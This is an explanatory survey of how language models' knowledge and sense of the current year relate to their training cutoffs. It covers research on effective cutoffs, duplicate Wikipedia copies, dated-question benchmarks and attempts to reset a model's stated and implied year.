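# Temporal alignment of language models to a specified date

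## What does it mean to align a language model to a date?

Temporal alignment is the attempt to make a language model's answers fit a chosen date, called the target date. If the target is the present, a question about income tax should return this year's rates. The target may also be in the past, since a historian might want answers as of 2010. A language model is a program that builds an answer one word at a time, using the words so far to assign a probability to each possible next word and then picking a likely one. This procedure doesn't keep track of the date, so any date in a model's answers comes from its training text or the prompt.

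### Where the dates come from

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of general text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next words more probable. In post-training, developers train it further on much smaller datasets, typically examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on a narrower set of examples.

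The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in the training data, as the developer reports it. For example, Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.1* on 1 September 2026, and the model's page lists a training cutoff of June 2026. The cutoff limits only how recent the text can be, and most of the text is older, some of it much older.

The reason is how developers gather it. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. A single crawl takes a median of 13.1 days, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), so the crawl has a fairly precise date, but the pages it collects vary in age. A crawler that visits in April 2019 collects whatever is online then, including a forum thread unchanged since 2006.

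*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of the text in C4, a widely used training set drawn from a single monthly web crawl in 2019. For a random million of its web addresses, the researchers looked up when the Internet Archive had first stored the page. They estimated that 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail ten to twenty years older than the crawl. These dates are rough. Some are too late, because the Archive sometimes finds a page many months after its creation, and others may be too early, because a page's text can change after it is first stored. The Archive also held only about 65% of the addresses. Even so, the figures show that the crawl contains text from many years before 2019.

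Books widen the range of dates further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a training set of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes American books from before 1929. One document can also appear in several versions. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues found 2016 versions of Wikipedia articles in a 2023 web crawl. They therefore distinguish a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best fits the model's knowledge. In their example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets advice based on the 2022 tax code.

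### Facts, the present year, and values

A date can determine which facts a model gives. Many facts, such as the name of a president or the team a basketball player plays for, come with what *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) calls an "expiration date".

Alignment to a date can also determine which year a model treats as the present. A model's stated year is the one it gives when asked what year it is. Its implied year is the year at which its verbs change from "was" to "is" or "will" when it continues phrases such as "In 2021 there". The present year matters whenever a question uses words like "now" or "five years ago".

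Finally, a date can govern a model's value defaults, meaning the moral and cultural positions it expresses or attributes to a society when the prompt names no period. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) stresses that societies change their values at different speeds and sometimes reverse course. A description of a country's attitudes can therefore go out of date, just as the name of its president can. A model trained on old text may also use outdated and biased language, a risk that *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with the growth of public support for Black Lives Matter in 2020.

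Setting one of these does not necessarily set the others. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took questions that named a year and replaced the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago", counting back from the year that the model had given as the present. All six models could do the subtraction, but they lost between 28% and 50% of the answers that they had got right with the year spelled out. The present year that a model states can also differ from the one it implies. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used a one-line instruction to reset the year in a small open model. This changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases and the implied year in 1.7%; they trace the implied year to pretraining and the stated year to post-training. Daryani and colleagues found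 that when a prompt already named a country, adding the year of its latest survey brought models' answers hardly any closer to the values recorded in that survey.

So "aligned to 2015" is an incomplete description of a model until someone adds what it is about the model that fits 2015.

### From misalignment to alignment

Researchers took up the subject because models got worse as the world changed. Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a second model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, which extended into the test years but left out the test articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each actual next word. Lower perplexity means better prediction. On two collections of news and one of scientific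 abstracts, the out-of-date model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, and the gap widened month by month. A model with 60% more parameters predicted better overall but got worse at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller, more up-to-date model was predicting better than the larger one.

The same team wrote 438 questions of the form "Who is the [government role] of [country/state] in [month/year]?" and used the questions about 2019 to test models whose training text ended in successive years from 2012 on. The longer before 2019 a model's training text ended, the fewer office-holders it named correctly.

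Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, used the term temporal misalignment for the gap between the period a model's training data comes from and the period in which the model is used. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for eight tasks and found that the loss in performance depended heavily on the task. Over five years, a classifier that assigned politicians' tweets to a party could lose 40 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A classifier that predicted star ratings from restaurant reviews lost only about one point. That makes sense, since the way people praise a meal changes slowly, whereas the politicians' tweets changed in both subject and party balance. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, but by 2020 the proportion had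 reversed. Fine-tuning on labelled examples from the target year helped much more than further pretraining on text from that year, which helped only a little.

This earlier work attributed the problem to the gap between when a model is trained and when it is used. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) instead locates it within the training period. The paper hypothesizes that pretraining leaves a model with "a chaotic sense of time". The model may have seen the answers for 2012, 2017 and 2022, with nothing to determine which of them an ordinary question calls for. The paper calls the remedy temporal alignment and defines exactly what counts as a right answer at a given date.

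### Right answers that depend on the date

Take a question q that mentions no date. Attach to it a list of records (a, s, e), where a is an answer, s the time from which it is correct and e the time until which it is correct. The valid answers to q at time t are then

A(q, t) = { a : some record (a, s, e) of q has s ≤ t ≤ e }

and a response is correct at t if it belongs to A(q, t). To align a model to a target date T is to make its responses to undated questions fall within A(q, T), for as many questions as possible.

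Let q be "Who is the president of the United States?" Since 2010 the records run as follows.

| Answer a | Correct from s | Correct until e |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | January 2009 | January 2017 |
| Donald Trump | January 2017 | January 2021 |
| Joe Biden | January 2021 | January 2025 |
| Donald Trump | January 2025 | (in office) |

With a target date of July 2012, A(q, T) contains only Obama. For the same question, it contains Trump in July 2018, Biden in July 2022, and Trump again in July 2026. Without temporal alignment, a model tends towards the name that its training text favours, and Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) point out in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* that a president's popularity in that text can skew the choice.

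The example also shows why one question cannot establish which date a model is aligned to, since "Donald Trump" is correct for both 2018 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test with 20,148 questions. To be included, a question needed five or more different answers over the years 2000 to 2023. The question about the president would just qualify, with Clinton, Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. They also worked in whole years, so both Obama and Trump count as correct for 2017.

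Strict membership in A(q, T) treats all wrong answers alike, which seems too harsh on answers that used to be correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report a softer score, which multiplies the credit for an outdated answer by 0.8 for every year between the target year and the nearest year in which the answer was correct. If the question is who the US president is and the target year is 2022, "Barack Obama", last correct in 2017, would get 0.8 to the fifth power, or about a third of full credit, while "Mitt Romney" would get none because he was never president.

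A model can also pass the test while getting the date of a fact wrong. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that a model correctly described Cheoyongmu, an item on UNESCO's heritage lists, as inscribed, but dated the inscription to December 2011 instead of November 2009.

Naming the year in the question writes t into q, but this works only some of the time. When Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, it correctly answered Nawaz Sharif. It gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he was not in office. People also rarely name the year. They ask who the prime minister is and expect an answer for the right date.

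### Choosing a fact and adding one

A model that misses its target date needs a different fix depending on whether its weights lack the right answer or contain it but make an answer from another year more probable.

There is good evidence that the same weights can store answers from different years. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They ran a prompt with one year, copied the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, and pasted it into a run with the other year. The answer for the first year became more probable and the answer for the second less so, while answers for other years hardly changed. This happened in all four models tested, so the year in the prompt helps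 to select among stored answers. The experiment covered only facts for which a model already gave the correct answer for at least two years, so it doesn't show how common such facts are.

Zhao and colleagues aimed for this kind of choosing. When they fine-tuned a model towards a year, they preferred training questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, hoping to steer it to facts it already held rather than teach it new ones. The two are hard to separate in practice, since fine-tuning on dated answers can do both at once.

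Several older methods add facts to a model. Developers can continue training it on newer text. Lazaridou and colleagues did this article by article as the news came in, and cut perplexity on newly common words such as "Novichok" from about 110 to 66, though the updates also made the model forget some older information. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and puts a current document into the prompt. The same team found that a model whose training text ended in 2008 did exactly as well on questions about 2009 news as one whose text ran through 2009, provided that the relevant article was supplied. Knowledge editing alters selected weights to change the model's output about one particular fact. Govindan and colleagues list longer prompts and faulty lookups among the drawbacks of retrieval, and computing time and forgetting among those of fine-tuning.

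How to align a model to a target date depends on where the date lies relative to the training cutoff. For a date after the cutoff, choosing among the facts the model has learned is useless, because the needed facts have to come from outside. For a date well before the cutoff, the model has to answer as though it had not learned what its training text recorded afterwards. For a date just before the cutoff, choosing among learned facts ought to be enough, but models don't manage it unaided. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, gave answers that fitted 2019 best.

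## How far behind its training cutoff does a model's knowledge lie, and why?

The lag between a model's knowledge and its training cutoff varies widely among models. Llama 2's answers fitted a date about three years before its cutoff, but several models released in 2026 have knowledge of financial events up to the cutoff their developers give, or a little beyond it. These results are hard to compare because the tests of Llama 2 measured which of several answers the model tended to give, while the tests of the 2026 models measured where knowledge of new events runs out.

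### The year that a model's answers fit

Zhao and colleagues built their dataset of 20,148 questions, TAQA, from tables in English Wikipedia. They took a copy from 1 January 2024 and kept the 17,932 tables that had information for every year from 2010 to 2023. A typical table might list a football club's managers by season. GPT-4 read the page title and a few rows of a table, wrote questions about it, and named the column that held the answers. A program could then look up the right answer for each year.

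The team removed near-duplicates and 90% of the questions whose answers were numbers or appeared more than 300 times, so that a model couldn't gain much by memorising common answers. When they checked 200 questions by hand, 185 were sound. Most of the other 15 came from tables without real dates, or from GPT-4 adding a condition that fixed the answer to one year. The answers to about 96% of the questions had changed since 2019, which makes the questions suitable for testing recent knowledge.

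Each response gets an F1 score for the words it shares with the right answer. If the right answer is "Carlo Ancelotti" and the model answers "Ancelotti", all of its words are right but it has supplied only half of the name, and the F1 score is 0.67. TAQA uses this score in three ways. Target-year F1 compares the response with the right answer for one chosen year. Maximum F1 compares it with the right answers for every year from 2000 to 2023 and keeps the best match, so it credits any answer that was ever right in that period. Decayed F1 is the softer score that gives partial credit for outdated answers. For a response r and a target year j it is

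F_decay(r, j) = max over years i of [ F1(r, answer for year i) × 0.8^|i − j| ]

Suppose the target year is 2022, the model gives the exact name of the person who held a post in 2019, and no later holder has a similar name. The match for 2019 is perfect and the distance is three years, so the score is 1 × 0.8³ = 0.512. Zhao and colleagues chose the factor 0.8 so that an answer three years out of date would earn about half credit.

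They then tested models before any temporal alignment. The prompt included five sample questions whose answers don't depend on the date, which showed the model the format without hinting at the year. The scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2021 answers | 2022 answers | 2022 answers, decayed | Any year's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | September 2021 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 22.9 | 46.5 |
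| LLaMA 65B | August 2022 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 26.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | September 2022 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |

Llama 2 scored 17.2 on the answers for 2022 and 55.9 when any year's answer counted. Its responses matched the answers for 2019 better than those for any other year. Its training data's incomplete coverage of 2022 can't explain much of this, because the data should have covered all of 2021 and it scored only 19.8 for that year.

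The figure of 55.9 somewhat overstates the model's knowledge. A test question has about 17 different answers on average, so a guess has many chances to match one of them, and a shared surname earns partial credit. The 2019 peak doesn't have this weakness, since each year is scored separately. The decayed score is also a clue to the size of the lag. It is 61% of the any-year score, as it would be if every credited answer were a little over two years out of date.

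Larger models recalled more answers but were nearly as bad at choosing the one for the right year. The smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 10.4 on 2022 answers and 41.1 on any year's answers, a ratio of about a quarter. The ratio for the largest, with 70 billion, was just under a third. Ordinary post-training didn't help either. Tülu 2, a version of the largest Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions, scored 16.2 on 2022 answers, slightly less than the original.

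### The version of a page that a model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues dated a model's knowledge by finding which of many versions of the same text it predicted best, instead of asking it questions. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gave each token in a text (a word or piece of a word) a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity tends to be low on a passage that was in the model's training data, and lower still if the passage appeared there many times.

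For text that changes, the team took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. They then averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5% because a page occasionally turns into a bare redirect. They rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, because the raw perplexities of unrelated models aren't comparable. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Some curves have a broad, shallow bottom, so their effective cutoff is better read as a range of months.

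News articles don't have monthly versions, so the team collected 500 different *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the month in which perplexity starts to rise. They tested only models whose web data ended in 2020, and perplexity rose early in that year, as expected.

On Wikipedia text, the lag varied by model. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia are early open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that same month. The developers of RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA, chose to include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. Model size did not affect the best-fitting date in the Pythia family or in LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion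 parameters.

The method also gave Llama 2 an effective cutoff well before its training cutoff, in line with the TAQA result. Cheng and colleagues couldn't check this against Llama 2's training data because Meta hasn't published it. Google's Gemma did better and matched Wikipedia as it was in roughly 2021. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models as a comparison for their test of verb tense. These models all had a training cutoff of December 2023, but their effective cutoffs were 37 to 63 months earlier.

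### Why old versions win

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data. For each Wikipedia page, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared each one with every monthly version of the page. They counted a document as a copy if changing fewer than a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and assigned it to the month of the version it matched most closely.

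In RedPajama's data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia copies came from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest in the months with the most copies. So the older copies, which far outnumbered the single up-to-date Wikipedia in the training data, had more influence on the model's knowledge.

Most of those older copies came from web crawls, which collect other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles for as long as they stay online. RedPajama drew on five crawls made between 2019 and 2023, each of which could bring in the old text again. Excluding Wikipedia's own site doesn't prevent this. FalconRW was trained only on web pages, with everything from that site removed, but it still fits the Wikipedia of January 2020 because other sites carry Wikipedia's articles.

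Developers try to remove repeated text before training, a step called deduplication, but in these datasets it missed copies that were identical or nearly so. FalconRW contains two copies of a passage on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers ([147] in one, [148] in the other). C4's deduplication was supposed to remove every repeat of any three-sentence passage, but it left two copies of an article on the actress Natalie Portman that differ in their line breaks. A biography of Adam Sandler appears ten times, word for word, in the crawled part of RedPajama.

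These results show that the effective cutoff corresponds to the number of copies across several sets of training data. The evidence that the copies determine the effective cutoff comes from Pythia, whose developers trained versions on both the ordinary Pile and a deduplicated one. The ordinary Pile deliberately includes its March 2020 Wikipedia three times. Deduplication removed the extra copies, and the resulting model no longer had a sharp minimum at March 2020. Its effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the older copies in the web crawls. Deduplication can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes deliberate repeats of a recent version but misses near-copies of earlier ones.

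Another proposed cause is that people have not yet written much about recent events. People write about an election for years afterwards, so a model whose training text ends soon after one is trained on only the earliest coverage. Zhao and colleagues offered this explanation for Llama 2's better scores on 2021 than on 2022, and for their finding that 2019 was the easiest year to align it to. They did not test it and left the study of the training data to later work. Anthropic's user tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* likewise describes models' knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche", but gives no measurements. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on duplicate copies.

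Post-training on old examples may also add to the lag. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a random sample of Natural Questions, a widely used set of search queries with answers, and its responses shifted towards 2017. They suspect this happened because much of the information in the dataset dates from around that year.

### Where knowledge of events runs out

TAQA and the perplexity method both compare old text with new. A question like "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" has no older answer, so it tests only whether the model has learned about the event. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions of this kind in *LLMLagBench*, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. They sampled about 80,000 news items, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand the ones nobody could have answered before the news broke.

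Each model could answer or write "I don't know", and a second model graded the answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the series of scores into stretches with different averages, adding a break only where it improved the fit by more than a set penalty. A break where the average score falls sharply marks a likely end of the training data.

For some models, the last big fall came close to the developer's stated cutoff. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until its stated cutoff of November 2024 and then dropped. Google's Gemma 3 27B fell in May 2024, three months before its stated cutoff. The gap was wider for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which fell in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff of July 2024.

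Many models also had an earlier break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate training phases, with a full body of text up to early 2023 and smaller additions later.

One reason to doubt this is that twelve of the 35 models, from nine developers including Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot, have their first break in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that something changed in the web text that all of them use. Refusals also make the breaks harder to interpret, because "I don't know" earns no credit whether or not the model has learned the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of questions about the period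 before its first break and 47% of questions about the period between its two breaks. The large fall at the end of a model's knowledge is much easier to trust than the small one in the middle.

The kind of fact also matters a great deal. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, the closing share prices of large companies and interest-rate decisions. It discounted questions that a model could answer correctly by repeating the previous month's figure, and corrected for the fact that interest rates usually stay the same. With these controls, guessing would give about 27% correct. The paper placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above the halfway point between guessing and its own accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

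GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's ended in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions, the same model's knowledge lasted until September 2023. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same stated cutoff, best fits the Wikipedia of May 2019. The lag behind that cutoff therefore ranges from three months to four and a half years, depending on the model and what the researcher measures. Knowledge of exact figures probably ends earlier than knowledge of news because far fewer pages repeat last month's exchange rate than report an actor's death. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

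### The developers' two dates

Some developers now document this gap themselves. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists for most models both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates were July 2025 and February 2025.

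A reader needs to know which date a page uses. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, lists Haiku 4.5 as trained on data up to July 2025 and doesn't mention February.

The two dates have since converged. Anthropic gives June 2026 as both for Claude Fable 5.1, and in November 2026 its *Models overview* listed June 2026 for its four latest models. Taken at face value, these dates mean that the models know the last month of their training text as well as the months before it.

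Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) test such claims in *FinCutBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 about events in the Chinese and US economies and markets. Models had to choose one of four options and couldn't refuse, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line in three parts: a high level, a straight decline and a low level. They call the first month at the low level the boundary.

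| Model | Developer's knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

None of these boundaries falls before the date the developer gives, and both OpenAI models' knowledge extends past that date. According to OpenAI, some of GPT-6 Astra's training data was collected as late as August 2026, which helps explain its later knowledge. Haiku 4.5's boundary matches its reliable date, five months before its training data ends, so for this model the distinction between the two dates reflects a real difference in knowledge.

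Harder questions in later months can't account for the falls. As a control, which the news test lacked, four older Qwen2.5 models released before any of the events answered the same questions. Their scores fell only three to five percentage points between the first four months and the last four, while GPT-6 Astra's fell 50.

The boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy, however, so its match with developers' dates is less impressive than it looks. Haiku 5.5's accuracy on these questions starts to fall in October 2025, eight months before the date through which Anthropic calls its knowledge most extensive and reliable, and reaches its low level in June 2026. One would expect a gradual decline if the model had seen too little recent text, though the test can't identify the cause. The date for Haiku 4.5 is also uncertain. The model got only 37% right for January 2025, against 27% for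 February, and when Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the boundary mostly fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

The boundary also differs between subjects within one model. Haiku 5.5 reaches its low level in March 2026 on the movements of whole markets, in June on industries and supply chains, and in August on economic policy and public affairs. The August date is at the edge of the period tested and is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's boundaries range from March to June.

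A model that knows about the events of June 2026 may still answer an undated question as of an earlier date. Each of these questions specifies a particular month and has one correct option, so the test doesn't show whether a model asked who currently holds an office would give the latest name or a more familiar one. The perplexity method could reveal a preference for older text, but it requires the probability a model assigns to each token of a given passage, which mostly limits it to open models.

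## What year does a model take it to be, and can that be reset?

After post-training, a model's stated year and the year implied by its verb tenses usually both fall within a year of its training cutoff, so they look like a single piece of knowledge. In August 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford tested whether they are one and found that none of three methods could reliably reset both.

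### A year from verb tense

The verb test uses an unfinished sentence, "In {year} there", and runs through the years one at a time. For each year, the researchers add up the probabilities that the model gives to "was" and "were" as the next word. They compare this with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first year y for which

P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

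If the past tense is more probable for years up to 2021 and the present or future is more probable from 2022, the model's implied year is 2022. The present and future tenses count together because English often uses one for the other, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". For years between 1950 and 2050, the five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so the comparison leaves out little of it.

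The switch from past to present also appeared with six other openings, including "In the magic show in {year}, there magically", for which the team counted verbs from a large dictionary list. Another twelve sentences put the verb before the year, as in "The economy was strong in {year}". But with these, the probability of both the past and the present version rose as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply.

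The main test covered 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. On average, the implied year was 0.85 years from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best. A version of the test with months, "In {year} {month} there", was 0.75 years off. These are the results for five of the models.

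| Model | Training cutoff | Best-fitting Wikipedia | Implied year | Implied month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| FalconRW 7B | January/February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |

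The verb test's advantage comes almost entirely from the newer models. For the five models trained on the Pile, whose text ends in 2020, the perplexity method misses the cutoff by six months and the verb test misses it by about five months. For the eight newer models, the perplexity method misses by about four years on average, and the verb test by a little over one year.

The table also shows that the verb test is less exact than its average suggests. RedPajama's implied year is 2021, but adding a month to the prompt moves the switch to January 2023. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has an implied month five years after its cutoff, and this result accounts for over half the total error in the monthly test. Without it, the average error would be about five months.

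The implied year follows the pretraining text closely. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, higher-quality selection. From the first stage to the second, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion version. The researchers then did the same calculation without a language model, by counting how often each verb directly follows "In {year} there" in a sample of the training text. This gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A looser count, of years and verbs that appear anywhere in the same sentence, gave 2017 and 2023. Post-training barely changed the implied year.

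### Is an old perplexity minimum a mistake?

Van Adrichem and colleagues count the gap between the date of the best-fitting Wikipedia version and the training cutoff as an error. That is reasonable for estimating an undisclosed training cutoff, and the verb test is clearly better at this. But Cheng and colleagues designed the perplexity method to find a single source's effective cutoff, which they expected to differ from the date when the training text ends.

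The early dates look correct as effective cutoffs. RedPajama's matches the age of most Wikipedia copies in its training data, which would be unlikely if the measurement were faulty. The dates are also stable. Cheng and colleagues got the same effective cutoffs for three models when they reduced the number of pages from 5,000 to a few hundred, or even 100, and the results became less consistent only at 50. So RedPajama does fit the Wikipedia of 2019 more closely, even though its training data also contains later text.

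There is less evidence for the five OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models that the Stanford team measured itself with the perplexity method. The team reports dates for these models, but no count of the Wikipedia copies in their training data that would explain those dates. Someone could do that count for OLMo 2, because its training data is public.

Neither paper tests why the two methods give such different dates. The likely reason is that extra copies of a 2019 Wikipedia article draw the model towards that version, but even large amounts of old text have little effect on the verb that follows "In 2022 there", because nearly all sentences that begin that way come from 2022 or later. If this explanation is right, a model can have an implied year close to its training cutoff while its knowledge of older subjects remains years behind.

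### The stated year comes from post-training

The researchers use ten prompts to find a model's stated year. They give base models, which don't reliably answer questions, text to continue, such as "Today, the year is". They give post-trained models questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The stated year is the average of the years in the model's answers, rounded to a whole year.

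At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B gave inconsistent answers about the current year. They averaged 2011, although the model's training cutoff was 2023, and the standard deviation between prompts was 15 years. It gave an average probability of only 6% to the year it produced. After supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023, whereas in the two stages of pretraining it had been 2008 and 2010.

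This could have happened because the model had learned to answer questions, or because it had picked up the year from the examples. To separate these explanations, the team repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. First they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model still gave a single year, but it was 2021, with an average probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned the same way on the unaltered examples, gave 2023 with a probability of 48%.

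Next they kept all the examples but added a constant to every number that could be a year. When they added 200, the model said the year was 2223. Across eight such shifts, from 35 years back to 200 years forward, the stated year was always within a year of the target. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the model's answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

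### How the two years differ inside the model

For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates it in each layer. The team looked for a direction in the space of activations (a one-dimensional subspace) that controls verb tense. An activation's position along this direction is a single number.

They searched for the direction in OLMo 2 7B with pairs of prompts such as "In 1850, there" and "In 2900, there". They ran both prompts and copied only the value along the direction from the second run into the first. If the direction controls tense, the model should then continue the 1850 prompt with a future-tense verb. They found such a direction at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22 of the model's 32 layers. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the proportion in which both prompts called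 for the same tense anyway. The same search in a model with random weights found no such direction.

The team interprets this as a form of factual recall, in which the model looks up a tense for a year much as it looks up a capital for a country. But in the early layers, the direction also works for numbers that aren't years. When the researchers took the value from the "1789" in the sum "732 - 1 + 1789", the swap still worked over 90% of the time in five of the early layers, though it became much less reliable in later ones. Swaps from phrases with no number, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed. At least in the early layers, then, the model seems to sort four-digit numbers into earlier and later ones, whether or not they refer to time.

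The team found no comparable mechanism for the stated year. They switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time at one token, and measured how much this changed the probability of the year in its answer. They tested ten versions each of four prompt wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The results were fairly consistent within a wording, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between wordings. The first token of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time.

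The same procedure showed a regular pattern for verb tense, with the year token mattering in early layers and the final token in late ones. This makes the contrast more convincing, but the evidence comes from one model of modest size, and a more sensitive method might find a common pathway for the stated year.

### Three attempts to reset the year

The simplest way to reset the year is to state it in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the sentence "The current year is [target year]" with every year from 1900 to 2250 on two fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B. The version with ordinary fine-tuning gave the target year in 50.7% of cases. The other version was fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", and it gave the target year in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than six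 months. So fine-tuning with only one year in the system prompt can teach a model to use whatever year the prompt contains.

The implied year matched the target in only 1.4% of cases for the first version and 1.7% for the second. It stayed within the range 2019–2030 regardless of the prompt.

The 1.7% amounts to six of the 351 targets, and all six must lie between 2019 and 2030, because the implied year never left that range. The prompt therefore worked for about half of the twelve targets in the range and for none outside it. Most of the 351 targets are years that no developer would want, such as 1904 or 2237. A chatbot usually needs the year it assumes moved forward by only a year or two, and for that a prompt works much more often than 1.7% suggests, though still not reliably.

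Larger and newer models gave mixed results. The team repeated the prompting test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The percentages show how often each year exactly matched the target.

| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
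| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

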